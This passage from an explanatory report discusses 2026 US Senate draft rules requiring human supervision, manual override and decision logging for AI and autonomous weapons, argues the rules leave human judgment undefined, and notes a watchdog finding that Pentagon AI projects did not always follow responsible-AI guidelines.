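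The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's rules would require people to be able to supervise the systems covered, intervene and take manual control. The systems would also have to give their controllers adequate data and record the information and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would provide some of the evidence missing from the argument over Bode and Watts's study.

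These are mostly requirements for equipment. NOTUS noted that the draft did not say what the human judgment should consist of. A version of AFATDS could meet every requirement and still send the guns the fire mission against the farm, as long as somebody could have stopped it. The records would help investigators afterwards because they could show that the staff had last looked at the barn eight hours beforehand.

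The committee's text was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the version the House of Representatives had passed. Even a clear rule would depend on the Pentagon following it. That same month, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a congressional watchdog's review of military AI projects, some of them for recognising targets. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always follow the department's guidelines closely.
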